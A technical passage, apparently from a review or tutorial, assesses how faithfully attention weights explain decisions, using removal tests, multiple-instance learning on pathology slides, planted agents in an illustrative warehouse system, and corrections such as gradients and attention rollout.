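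In the text models, attention usually beat the random order but often did much worse than gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. All the rankings needed surprisingly many removals, and for several models the median text kept its original classification until nearly everything had been removed. Even a correct ranking is a poor explanation if it gives a long list of equally necessary words.

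The number of removals needed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. It was lower when each vector included information only from neighboring words than with a recurrent encoder, and much lower with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention also did as well as ranking by gradients or better. A layer over separately encoded reports resembles the models without an encoder, so this part of the study supports using its weights to judge which reports mattered. Even in those models, though, ranking by the gradient times the weight often changed the decision with fewer removals, and in a simple layer that product is the contribution.

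In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the removals. Ordinary recurrent models again needed many removals before their decisions changed, except in question answering, where removing the items with the highest attention weights first changed the decision quickly. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' argument that weights matter more when an outside query helps set them.

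### Reports that oppose the decision

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a report supported the decision or opposed it. The clerk's report has a weight of 9%, which looks like weak support for holding the chocolates, but it was the strongest argument for releasing them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They counted a violation if the explanation had given the input a positive weight but removing it raised confidence. They averaged over three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask word or a vector of zeros. The table gives average violation rates over six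 kinds of task, including questions about images.

| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × length of the value | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In transformers, the input with the most attention opposed the prediction almost as often as a randomly ranked one. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector, much as Hazard and colleagues did for road users, helps only a little because the product, like the weight itself, is never negative. Multiplying the weight by the gradient can produce a negative score, and this method had by far the lowest violation rate in the table.

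Liu and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the gradient's sign, but their figures suggest that its size also helped. On one set of questions about images, the rate fell from 40% to 27% when they used only the sign, to 25% when they used only the size, and to 6% when they used both. The size can't show direction, so it must have helped by moving a different input to the top of the list, one that more often supported the prediction.

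Whether the chocolates count as a violation depends on the removal method. The image model has the largest weight. If the other weights are rescaled, removing it raises the probability of "hold" from 57% to 66%, which is a violation. If they aren't rescaled, the probability falls to 55%, which is not. Averaging over several methods, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the overall violation rate less dependent on any one method, but it doesn't determine whether a single case like this one is a violation.

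### Retests on language models

Two studies from 2026 examine how the removal procedure affects the results for language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks in English. They averaged the attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens that ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. The share of the prediction that survived is

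(s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. The authors' example is a film review containing the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full review scores 0.78, an empty one 0.50, and the two words alone 0.72, so they preserve 79% of the prediction. With other words filling the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the share falls to 39%.

A high share means little if any random fifth of the text would do as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compared each explanation with 50 random sets of the same size and reported how many it beat. They regard a win rate above 55% as positive evidence and one below 50% as worse than random. These are some of the win rates:

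| Model and task | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, sentence pairs | 64.0% | 68.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% | 40.5% |

Changing the removal method moved attention across the 55% line in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. The average over all 28 was 64% with deletion and 62% with replacement, so the choice of method matters much more for judging one system than for drawing a general conclusion about attention. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deletion is especially harsh on long reviews because it leaves badly broken text. Replacement keeps the length but adds words that may carry their own signals.

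Attention did better than gradients here, the reverse of Serrano and Smith's result. With deletion, attention did worse than random in 4 of the 28 combinations and gradients in 14. In some short reviews, the gradients highlighted the word "a" rather than the adjectives. So although Bastings and Filippova are right that a direct measure fits the developer's question better, a particular gradient method can still give a worse answer than attention.

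The test also differs from the earlier ones by keeping the top inputs instead of removing them. It shows whether those inputs are enough for the prediction, which they can be without being necessary.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in an older measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. An explanation with generally higher scores keeps more words and so preserves more of the prediction. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 for how well the kept words preserve the prediction, while attention kept about 17 and got 0.052.

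To make the comparison fair, they raised every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average chance of keeping a word is the same:

(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of words and π is the target, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, attention preserved the prediction better than random scores did, scoring 0.493 against 0.427 on one language model and 0.461 against 0.365 on the other. Four gradient methods scored between 0.458 and 0.505, about the same as attention.

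The results for removing important words are less clear. On one of the models, attention averaged 0.768, below random scores at 0.779 and the gradient methods at 0.864 to 0.887, but a single dataset of yes-or-no questions produced this gap. Over the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.567, compared with 0.502 for random scores and 0.542 to 0.552 for the gradient methods. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, has the best overall average for removal on both models, though that average relies on the same yes-or-no dataset.

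With that model, zeroing each token in turn took about 145 times as long as using attention but scored almost the same on both measures (0.495 compared with 0.493 for preserving the prediction, and 0.766 compared with 0.768 for removal). Evidently, measuring each input's effect separately doesn't guarantee good results when a test removes many inputs together.

### Why the removal method can change the verdict

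Every method of removing a report puts something in its place, so the measured effect depends on both the report and its substitute. Leaving a gap replaces the report with zero, and rescaling the remaining weights replaces it with the average of the other reports. A third method replaces it with an ordinary report from the same agent, taken from another case.

Suppose the usual pallet is fine and each agent's usual report has a value of −2. If the scores stay the same, replacing the reports on the chocolates with these usual reports, one at a time, changes the output by −1.40 for the image model, −0.98 for the logger program and +0.09 for the clerk. The sizes of the changes now follow the same order as the weights, and replacing either of the first two reports would release the pallet. Leaving a gap in place of the image model's report had almost no effect because its value was close to zero,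 but that is far from its usual value of −2.

The methods also differ in whether the rest of the system can adjust to the removal. In a language model, removing a word can change where the model attends next. Huang and Chan ran their tests both with attention recomputed after each change, which is closer to rescaling, and with the original attention held fixed, which is closer to leaving a gap. Holding attention fixed changed the result for the model where attention had scored slightly below random for removal. Attention then scored above random, 0.516 to 0.466.

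To find out what would happen if the logger program went offline, an engineer should remove its report and let softmax rescale the remaining weights. To find out why this pallet was held when most are released, it is better to replace the report with ordinary ones, preferably from several pallets, because any one may be unusual. Neither test shows whether the warehouse could do without the logger program permanently, because a system trained without it might learn to get the same information from the clerk. Answering that question requires training a second version.

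## Testing the weights where the right answer is known

Changing the weights and removing reports both show which reports a trained system depends on, but not whether those are the right ones. An experimenter can test this by building cases where certain inputs determine the answer, training the system on the answers alone, and checking whether those inputs get the largest weights. The rover game allowed a simple version of this check because its rules fixed which tower each rover needed.

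Testing the weights where the right answer is known measures task relevance. The result is also evidence about faithfulness if the system could not have reached the right answers without weighting the right inputs, but some experiments don't meet this condition.

### Sets of items with a single label

The closest well-studied match to a set of reports is *multiple-instance learning*, in which training data consist of sets of items and each set has one label. Researchers call the set a *bag*. In the standard version, every item has a hidden label y_k of 0 or 1, and the bag's label is

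Y = max_k y_k

so a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. Pathology is the main application. A slide of tissue is cut into thousands of small image patches, and the diagnosis tells the system that the slide contains cancer but not where. A shipment with several reports and one known outcome has the same form. However, a layer over agents can be told who sent each report, while the items in a bag are anonymous and usually far more numerous.

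In 2018, Ilse and colleagues introduced attention pooling for bags, using the query-free design described earlier. They argued that in a positive bag the high weights should go to the *key instances*, the items whose hidden label is 1. To test the method, they filled bags with images of handwritten digits and labeled a bag positive if it contained a 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. With few training bags, attention classified new bags better than pooling by the average or the maximum. In an example with 13 digits, the weights highlighted every 9. The paper also shows a heat map of colon tissue that largely matches the cells experts had marked.

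These examples are encouraging, but a few pictures don't show how often the weights are right. The heat map also exaggerates contrast, because Ilse and colleagues rescaled its weights so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1. Some patches would stand out even if all the original weights had been nearly equal.

### A hundred trainings of each design

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, replaced examples with a score and repeated the training many times. Their bags contained 250 items of one of three kinds: lists of four random numbers, images of digits, or measurements of 27 proteins in single cells from breast tumors. Each kind of data had an irrelevant population, 0, and up to two important ones, 1 and 2. Among the digits, for instance, 3 was population 1, 9 was population 2, and all the others were irrelevant. Three rules set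 the label of a bag:

- *Any*: positive if population 1 is present.
- *AND*: positive if populations 1 and 2 are both present.
- *XOR*: positive if exactly one of them is present.

For each of the nine combinations, Haab and colleagues searched for the designs with the best accuracy on validation data, as a developer would without knowing which items were important. They then trained each of the five best designs 100 times from different random starting points.

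Haab and colleagues scored the weights by the area under the ROC curve, which they call IAUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen important item has a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the weights separate the two groups perfectly, and random weights would score 0.5. The measure uses only the order of the weights, so it doesn't assume that a particular value, such as 0.2, has a fixed meaning. They called a design bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65.

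The last three columns of the table give the percentage of poor scores for single models, for averages over 20 models of the same design, and for averages over 20 models of several designs.

| Data and rule | Mean IAUC | Bad designs, out of 5 | Poor, single model | Poor, 20 of one design | Poor, 20 of several designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, any | 0.75 | 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
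| Random numbers, AND | 0.59 | 5 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random numbers, XOR | 0.72 | 5 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, any | 0.80 | 0 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 2 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, any | 0.76 | 1 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, AND | 0.75 | 3 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, XOR | 0.77 | 3 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

The weights were informative in most runs, but an average of 0.75 to 0.80 for the simplest rule still means that an irrelevant item outranks an important one in a fifth to a quarter of comparisons. The AND rule was the hardest for each kind of data. Even a good score on this rule can't show that the two populations mattered only in combination. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Symb-xMIL* about pathology heat maps, which highlight regions but don't show how the model combines the evidence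 from them.

The most worrying failures were in highly accurate models. With random numbers and the "any" rule, every model reached 100% accuracy on the validation data, yet for one design the best and worst IAUC differed by 0.74. For one design on the digits with XOR, the gap was 0.83 even among the most accurate tenth of the runs. The worst of those runs can't have scored above 0.17, so its weights ranked the items almost backwards.

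Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the weights. The rank correlation between them ranged from −0.03 to 0.12 for the digits and the cells. It was higher for random numbers with AND (0.50) and XOR (0.65), where some models had not fully learned the task.

The random-number task shows how a model can classify perfectly and still have meaningless weights. Under the "any" rule, about half the items in a positive bag come from population 1, whose numbers average 1, while irrelevant numbers average 0. A plain average over the bag is therefore about 0.5 if the bag is positive and about 0 if it is negative. With 250 items, this average varies by only about 0.07 by chance, so equal weights are enough to classify almost every bag correctly. The model could classify the bags without finding the important items, so its weights could end up at almost any values. This is a weakness of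 the test as much as of attention, and the same problem led Wiegreffe and Pinter to drop the news tasks.

### Averaging the weights of several models

Since most runs had reasonable weights, Haab and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 models for each bag. This removed all the poor scores in six of the nine combinations when the 20 models shared one design, and in seven when they came from several designs. Mixing designs is safer because some designs fail in most of their runs, and averaging 20 models of such a design doesn't help.

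The AND rule remained a problem. With random numbers, 15.3% of the mixed averages were still poor, and with digits, mixing designs did no better than repeating one. Haab and colleagues suspect that the models disagreed too much about which items to weight, and suggest that a majority vote might work better than an average, but they didn't test this.

Averaging also changes what the weights describe. Suppose the warehouse uses one model, but its manager sees the average weights of 20. If that model is one of the poor ones, the average may correctly show which reports the task required without showing that this model relied on other reports. Averaged weights are useful for learning about the task, but they don't explain a single model's decision. A warehouse that averaged the decisions of all 20 models would have more reason to use averaged weights, though it should average the contributions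 instead, since each model has its own values.

### Which items, and for which answer

When a bag has more than two possible labels, attention weights can also fail to show which labels an item supports. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) distinguishes *which* items were important from *what* answer each one supported. In its test with digits, bags in class 1 have an 8 but no 9, class 2 a 9 but no 8, class 3 both, and class 0 neither. An 8 is therefore evidence for classes 1 and 3 and against classes 0 and 2. In a bag with both digits, the attention weights correctly picked out the 8 and the 9, but they couldn't show that the 8 counted against class 2, because an item's weight is the same for every class.

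Early and colleagues compared attention with methods that rerun the model on parts of the bag. One method removes each item in turn, another gives the model each item alone, and their own method, MILLI, runs the model on many subsets and fits a linear formula to the results. They scored each ranking by how close to the top it put the right items, with 1 as a perfect score. These are the results for the attention model:

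| Ranking | Four-class digits | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Each item removed | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Each item alone | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| MILLI | 0.917 | 0.810 |

Removing single items worked no better than attention on colon tissue, where 27% of the items were important and the rest of the bag made up for the loss of any one. Giving the model one item at a time avoids this problem, but it is less suitable for the digits, where the meaning of an 8 depends on whether the bag also contains a 9.

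A second measure in the same study is how much the model's output for a class falls when items are removed from the top of a ranking, compared with removal in random order. On the digits, attention scored 0.002 and MILLI 0.181, but attention's low score is probably not strong evidence against it. Early and colleagues averaged the score over all four classes, and attention uses the same ranking for each. If the outputs are probabilities, they always add up to 1, so a fall in one class's output is matched by an equal total rise in the others, and the average for any such ranking is close to zero however good the ranking is.

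*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment on the same kind of bags, separates the two questions more cleanly. It scored weights by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the top of the ranking contains few wrong items. Plain attention scored 86.8 out of 100 for finding items that supported the correct label, compared with 30.6 for random weights. When the lowest weights were used to find evidence against the label, the average score over both kinds of evidence was 53.1, which implies a worse-than-random score of about 19 for the opposing items. Opposing items evidently receive a lot of attention too, so a low weight indicates that an item is irrelevant rather than that it opposes the label.

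### Expert marks on pathology slides

Experts have marked the tumors on some pathology slides, so attention weights can be checked against a known answer on real data. Chraki and colleagues trained several models on CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides, using only the label of each slide. The weights of plain attention matched the marked tumors with a score of 93.2. Plain attention was the baseline for their own method, so they had no reason to overstate its score. The result is therefore good evidence that attention can find the right items in a realistic task with a simple "any" rule.

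Another model, TransMIL, classified the slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9 out of 100, but its attention scored only 28.2. TransMIL lets the patches exchange information before pooling, so a patch of healthy tissue can carry information about a tumor elsewhere. This is the problem described earlier for encoders that mix reports, and here it barely reduced accuracy, so developers checking accuracy would have had little sign of it.

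*Oral cancer detection and interpretation* (Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues, 2022) was less favorable to plain attention. The researchers had cell samples from 24 patients, with an average of about 9,300 cells per patient in the sets they reviewed. They first built an artificial version with digits in place of cells, matching the colors, blur and number of images, and made the digit 4 the sign of disease. The attention model could find the 4s only when they made up at least 10% of a patient's images, and it tended to favor images of a certain color or orientation, though neither was related to the label. A simpler method, which gave every cell its patient's label and trained an ordinary classifier, did better on average.

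On the real samples, an expert examined the 36 highest-ranked cells for each patient the models had classified as having cancer. Only 18% of the sets chosen by attention contained any reactive or abnormal cells, compared with 28% for the simpler method. Most of the other sets showed normal cells, many of them orange or pink surface cells. Koriakina and colleagues suggest that these surface cells were more common in the patients with cancer in this small dataset. If so, the weights may have correctly shown which cells the model relied on, and the expert disagreed because the model had learned the wrong sign of cancer, not because the weights were faulty.

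Experts' approval of a heat map is weaker evidence than a score against marks made in advance. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents its heat maps, which pathologists had reviewed, as qualitative evidence only. Some patch always has the largest weight, even on a healthy slide, so Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, propose testing whether a highly weighted patch really differs from similar normal tissue. An ordinary significance test would give too many false alarms because the patch was selected for being unusual. Their test corrects for how both the patch and the normal tissue were chosen.

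Removal tests on slides give mixed results. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) averaged results over nine datasets and nine models. Keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered the F1 score by 0.078, while removing those patches changed it by only 0.033. They conclude that the patches attention selects are neither sufficient nor necessary.

Their more detailed results for one dataset are more favorable to attention. They searched each slide for separate groups of eight patches that could each preserve the model's prediction alone, and found at least two such groups on 73% of slides. Groups chosen by attention did this on 71% of slides and random groups on 0.4%. When the same evidence appears in many places, removing the top patches will have little effect even if the ranking is right.

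Marks are also unavailable for many tasks. Pathologists can't outline the part of a slide that reveals a genetic mutation if they don't know what to look for, so removal is the main check for such biomarker tasks. *xMIL* (Hense et al., 2024) reports that tracing a prediction back through the network gave more faithful explanations than earlier methods, with the clearest gains on these tasks.

### Planting agents with known roles

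The same approach works for a layer over agents. A designer simulates agents whose usefulness is known, trains the layer on the outcomes alone, and scores the weights. Here is one possible design for the warehouse, in which half the pallets are food, half are faulty, and the agents' errors are independent except for the copy's:

| Agent | Right about food | Right about other goods |
|---|---|---|
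| Accurate | 90% | 90% |
| Copy | repeats the accurate agent | repeats the accurate agent |
| Noisy | 60% | 60% |
| Specialist | 98% | 50% |
| Irrelevant | 50% | 50% |

The log-odds rule gives the best decision. For food, the specialist's weight of 3.89 exceeds the combined 2.60 of the accurate and noisy agents, so the system should always follow the specialist. For other goods, it should always follow the accurate agent. The system is then correct for 98% of food decisions and 90% of the others, or 94% overall. A majority vote of the five agents would be correct about 88% of the time, and no rule that ignores the type of goods can exceed 90%.

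These figures help the designer avoid the flaw in the random-number task. If the type of goods appears only in the query, a system must change its weights from case to case to exceed 90%. The layer also needs to know which agent sent each report. The designer should reassign the roles between runs, so that a preference for the first agent in the list isn't mistaken for evidence that the layer has learned the roles.

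Before training, the designer writes down which agent should have the most weight in each kind of case. The accurate agent and its copy count as one source, with their weights added, because training can divide the weight between them in any way. The score for a food pallet can then be the share of the other three sources that have less weight than the specialist, which is the IAUC with a single important item. These three training runs are invented for illustration:

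| Food pallets | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all goods | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Weight on specialist | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weight on accurate agent and copy | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Weight on noisy agent | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weight on irrelevant agent | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Score of the weights | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Score of the contributions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

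In runs 1 and 3, every report has a value of 1 or −1, so weights and contributions have the same size. In run 2, the values have a size of 2 for the specialist, 1 for the accurate agent and its copy, 0.2 for the noisy agent, and 0 for the irrelevant one. The specialist contributes 0.50, and the accurate agent and its copy together contribute 0.35, so the system correctly follows the specialist. The irrelevant agent has 30% of the weight but no influence. This failure resembles those Haab and colleagues found, and it can't be detected from the decisions.

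Run 3's weights score better than run 2's, although its decisions are worse. In run 3, the system never learned to use the specialist, and its weights reflect this accurately. A low score can therefore mean either that the weights are misleading or that the system learned the wrong thing. The designer can tell which by checking the accuracy and the removal effects.

The score for other goods is less informative because equal weights would already make it perfect. They would give the accurate agent and its copy 0.4 together and each other source 0.2. Equal weights would score only 0.33 on food pallets, so the designer should report the two kinds of goods separately.

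A handful of training runs is not enough to test a layer's weights reliably. If one run in ten has misleading weights, the chance of seeing no such run is 59% with five runs, 12% with 20, and 0.5% with 50. A small layer over five agents trains quickly, so 50 or 100 runs are practical. The results should include the share of poor runs as well as the average. A designer who uses some runs to choose between layers should score the chosen layer on new runs.

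### From planted agents to real ones

The test has to resemble the real task for its result to carry over. Passing with the agents above shows that a layer can follow one good source at a time. If some real decisions require two reports together, such as a warm lorry and papers that list chocolates, the designer should also build an AND rule into the test, because the weights did worst on AND rules in the experiments of Haab and colleagues.

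A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If the weights mislead in a simple task with clean data, there is little reason to trust the same layer on a harder one. In the oral cancer study, attention favored irrelevant colors among the digits, and a similar problem appeared in the real samples, where it ranked distinctively colored normal cells highly. A pass is weaker evidence because a planted irrelevant agent is unrelated to the outcome, while a real distraction may be correlated with it, as those normal cells seem to have been. The test also evaluates the design and training method rather than each trained copy, and the 100 repeated runs showed that one copy of a good design can still have poor weights.

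Planting agents among the real ones narrows this gap. Using past shipments with known outcomes, a designer can keep the real reports and add three agents: one that gives the right answer 90% of the time, a copy of the clerk, and one that returns the logger program's reports from other pallets chosen at random. The last agent's reports look real but contain no information about the case. Its average weight over many runs shows how much weight the layer gives to a useless report, so a similar weight on a real agent is no evidence that the agent matters. The added agents change the layer because they take a share of the weight and may replace a real agent as the best source. The designer should therefore also train versions without them and check that the real agents keep the same order.

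## Correcting the weights, and designing layers that are easier to read

In one of the invented training runs above, the irrelevant agent had 30% of the weight but no influence, because its value was zero. Multiplying each weight by its value corrects this misreading without changing the layer. Two other problems need different repairs. Information may have passed between the reports before pooling, in which case part of the weight on one agent should be credited to another. The decision may also depend on information that never passes through the layer.

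### Values that are large, small or opposed

When a value is a single number, a report's contribution is its weight times its value. For vectors, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) uses the length of the weighted value, ‖a_i v_i‖, measured after the layer's last matrix transforms it.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, which gives very large weights to the marker that separates sentences. Earlier work had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They found that this is because the marker's values are short, and tend to be shortest where its weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their values. Rarer words tended to have longer values (0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to the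 weight (0.06). A layer over agents could likewise learn to ignore an agent by shrinking its values, which the weights would not show.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation system to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, replacing the weight with the length of the weighted value lowered the error rate, measured against reference alignments, from 29.8% to 25.0%. The correction requires no retraining and doesn't affect accuracy. The result shows that the corrected weights pick out the right words more often, but it doesn't show that the system relied on those words.

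A length has no sign, so for the chocolates it would not show that the clerk opposed holding the pallet. A length also includes content that the decision network ignores. A value of (3, 4) has length 5, but if the network multiplies its components by 4 and −3 and adds the results, it gets 0.

Weight times gradient corrects both faults because the gradient reflects how the decision network responds. In the violation test described earlier, it gave far fewer misleading results than weight times length. It requires one backward pass through the network. However, a gradient describes only small changes. If three alarming reports have made the network almost certain, a small change to any one of them barely affects its output, so all three can look unimportant.

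### What the weights leave out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically what other explanations capture and weights do not. Their model has one attention layer followed by a linear step. With one head, let e_i be the encoded report. Its value, as it reaches the decision, is v_i = u · e_i, and its score is s_i = w · e_i, where u and w are vectors that don't depend on the report. The gradient of the output is then

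∂o/∂e_i = a_i u + a_i(v_i − o) w

The first term is the effect of changing the report's value. The second is the effect of changing its score, and it contains the same a_i(v_i − o) that governs training. The weight multiplies both terms, but it doesn't reflect either u or how the value compares with the average. Because of u, a report with a positive weight can have a negative effect.

Suppose a small change in a report raises its value and its score equally. For the chocolates, the output then changes at a rate of 0.54 for the image model, 0.66 for the logger program and −0.21 for the clerk. The change makes the clerk's value less opposed to holding, but the higher score also gives more weight to that value of −3, and the net effect is a lower output.

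Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. In long texts, the coefficient for a word that occurs once is approximately

1.5 (a_i v_i − a_i′ v_i′)

where v_i′ is the value of the placeholder, and a_i′ is the weight it would get in a text consisting only of placeholders. LIME therefore measures a contribution relative to a substitute, much like the earlier test that replaced each report with the agent's usual one. If v_i is zero, the weight a_i drops out of the formula, however large it is.

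Their example is a sentence stating that attention-based explanations are popular but questionable. The attention weights ranked "popular" highest, while LIME and the gradient methods did not. Only LIME and the product of gradient and input showed that "questionable" counted against a positive classification.

The proofs cover a single layer with no nonlinear step after it. This limits how well they apply to language models, but the warehouse system is close to that setup. The approximation for LIME needs texts of at least a few dozen words, so it doesn't apply to five reports. With so few, an engineer can compute the output for every subset anyway.

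### Reports that have already mixed

None of these corrections helps if the vector labeled "logger program" already contains the clerk's report. *Attention rollout* tries to trace the information back to its source. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised it for networks in which each layer adds the attention output to the vector already there. They treat the old vector and the attention output as equal halves, so layer l has the matrix

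A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

where W_l contains the attention weights and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each vector's copy of itself. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each original input's share.

Suppose the logger program and the clerk exchange information in one layer, and a second layer pools the results. In the exchange, the logger's position gives weights of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the clerk, and the clerk's position gives 0.1 to the logger and 0.9 to itself. After halving and adding the old vectors, the logger's position is 0.6 logger and 0.4 clerk, and the clerk's is 0.05 logger and 0.95 clerk. If the pooling layer then gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the shares are

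logger: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

clerk: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.565

The pooling weights make the logger program look more than twice as important as the clerk, while rollout ranks the clerk higher. The pooling layer has no halving step because its output doesn't include an old vector.

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds how much could flow from each input to the output. From the logger program's report, 0.6 can flow through its own position and 0.05 through the clerk's, for a total of 0.65. The amounts for the clerk's report are 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.70. These totals are upper limits rather than shares, so they don't add up to 1.

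Rollout is exact in this example if the exchange layer passes on the reports unchanged. If the layer multiplies them by 0.1 first, the pooled vector is 65% logger and 35% clerk, close to the raw weights. If it multiplies them by −1, the two reports enter the pooled vector with equal size and opposite signs. Rollout gives 0.435 and 0.565 in all three cases because it ignores the values. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, so it can't show which decision an input supported.

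Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that reads a sentence up to a missing verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and compared the effects with the attention rankings. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

The raw weights of the first layer, where mixing has not yet happened, reached a correlation of 0.69, so on this task reading the weights before the mixing worked almost as well as tracing them through it. In a second model, which classified film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for raw weights.

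Rollout takes little computation. The computation for flow grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, which is acceptable for five agents, but *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too much for large language models. For a small layer, it is usually better to remove a report before the encoders exchange information, then recompute everything. This captures the report's effect through every position and accounts for the values, but requires one run of the encoders per agent.

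### Routes around the layer

Attention weights divide up only what passes through the attention layer. In actor-attention-critic, the agent's own vector bypasses this layer, as does the constant c(s) in Qatten.

Suppose the warehouse's designer passes the delivery record straight to the decision network, which adds 0.9 to the output for chocolates. The output becomes 1.186, or 77% for "hold". If the pooled output were zero, the total would still be 0.9, or 71%. Removing any one report and rescaling the other weights would still leave the pallet in the warehouse. "Image model, 67%" would then be a share of the pooled output, which contributes only 0.286 of the 1.186.

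To find such routes, an engineer can first list every input of the decision network. The engineer can then test them by replacing the pooled output with the one from a randomly chosen pallet, keeping the delivery record, and counting how many decisions change over many pallets. The reverse test keeps the pooled output and replaces the record. If replacing the pooled output rarely changes the decision, the weights explain the decision poorly, even if they describe the layer accurately. Training a version without the reports tests whether the system needs them, which is a separate question.

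Removing the direct route makes the weights easier to interpret, but it can reduce accuracy, because the delivery record can then affect the decision only through the weights. It may be better to keep the route and show its effect separately, which is easy when the decision is a sum.

### Layers that add one term per report

In an *additive layer*, the output is a sum with one term for each report:

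output = f₀(case) + Σ f_i(report i, case)

Ordinary attention also adds up contributions, but softmax makes each contribution depend on the other agents' scores. If the clerk's score for the chocolates rose from 0 to 2, the image model's contribution would fall from 0.067 to 0.042 even though its own report hadn't changed. In an additive layer, its contribution would stay the same. Removing a report there by replacing its term with zero changes the output by exactly that term, whichever other reports are present, so the term is also the report's Shapley value.

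A simple way to build such a layer is to give each report its own gate, a weight between 0 and 1 computed from its score by the logistic function. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give gates of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which no longer have to add up to 1. The terms for the chocolates would be 0.09, 1.46 and −1.50, and the output would be 0.05. A designer would have to train the layer with these gates from the start, because softmax and the gates turn the same scores into different decisions.

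An additive layer can fail when reports matter in combination. Suppose the image model reports whether the photographs show chocolates or bricks, the clerk reports which of the two the papers list, and the system should hold the pallet when the reports disagree. The output must be positive for the two mismatches and negative for the two matches. But in an additive layer, the outputs for the two mismatches have the same total as the outputs for the two matches, because each total includes the term for every possible report once. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no additive layer can apply this rule.

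Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, add terms for pairs of agents to handle some of these cases. Their system is a successor to Qatten that combines the agents' estimates Q_i into a team estimate during training:

Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ_i α_i f_i(Q_i) + Σ_{i<j} α_ij f_ij(Q_i, Q_j)

Each f is a small network whose output never falls when an agent's estimate rises. The α are softmax weights over all the single and paired terms, computed from the state s and a summary of what each agent has observed. Five agents require 15 terms and 20 agents require 210.

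In one of Liu, Zhu and Chen's games, agents collect food, and some food requires two agents together. In one scene, two agents have weights of 0.02 and 0.03, while their pair has 0.10. Liu, Zhu and Chen take this as a sign that the agents have learned to cooperate. But these are attention weights, and a weight of 0.10 is hard to interpret without the size of the term it multiplies. Their plots of the whole term, α_i f_i(Q_i), are better evidence. They trained ten models on one StarCraft map, and the plotted curves had a standard deviation of 0.124, which they regard as stable.

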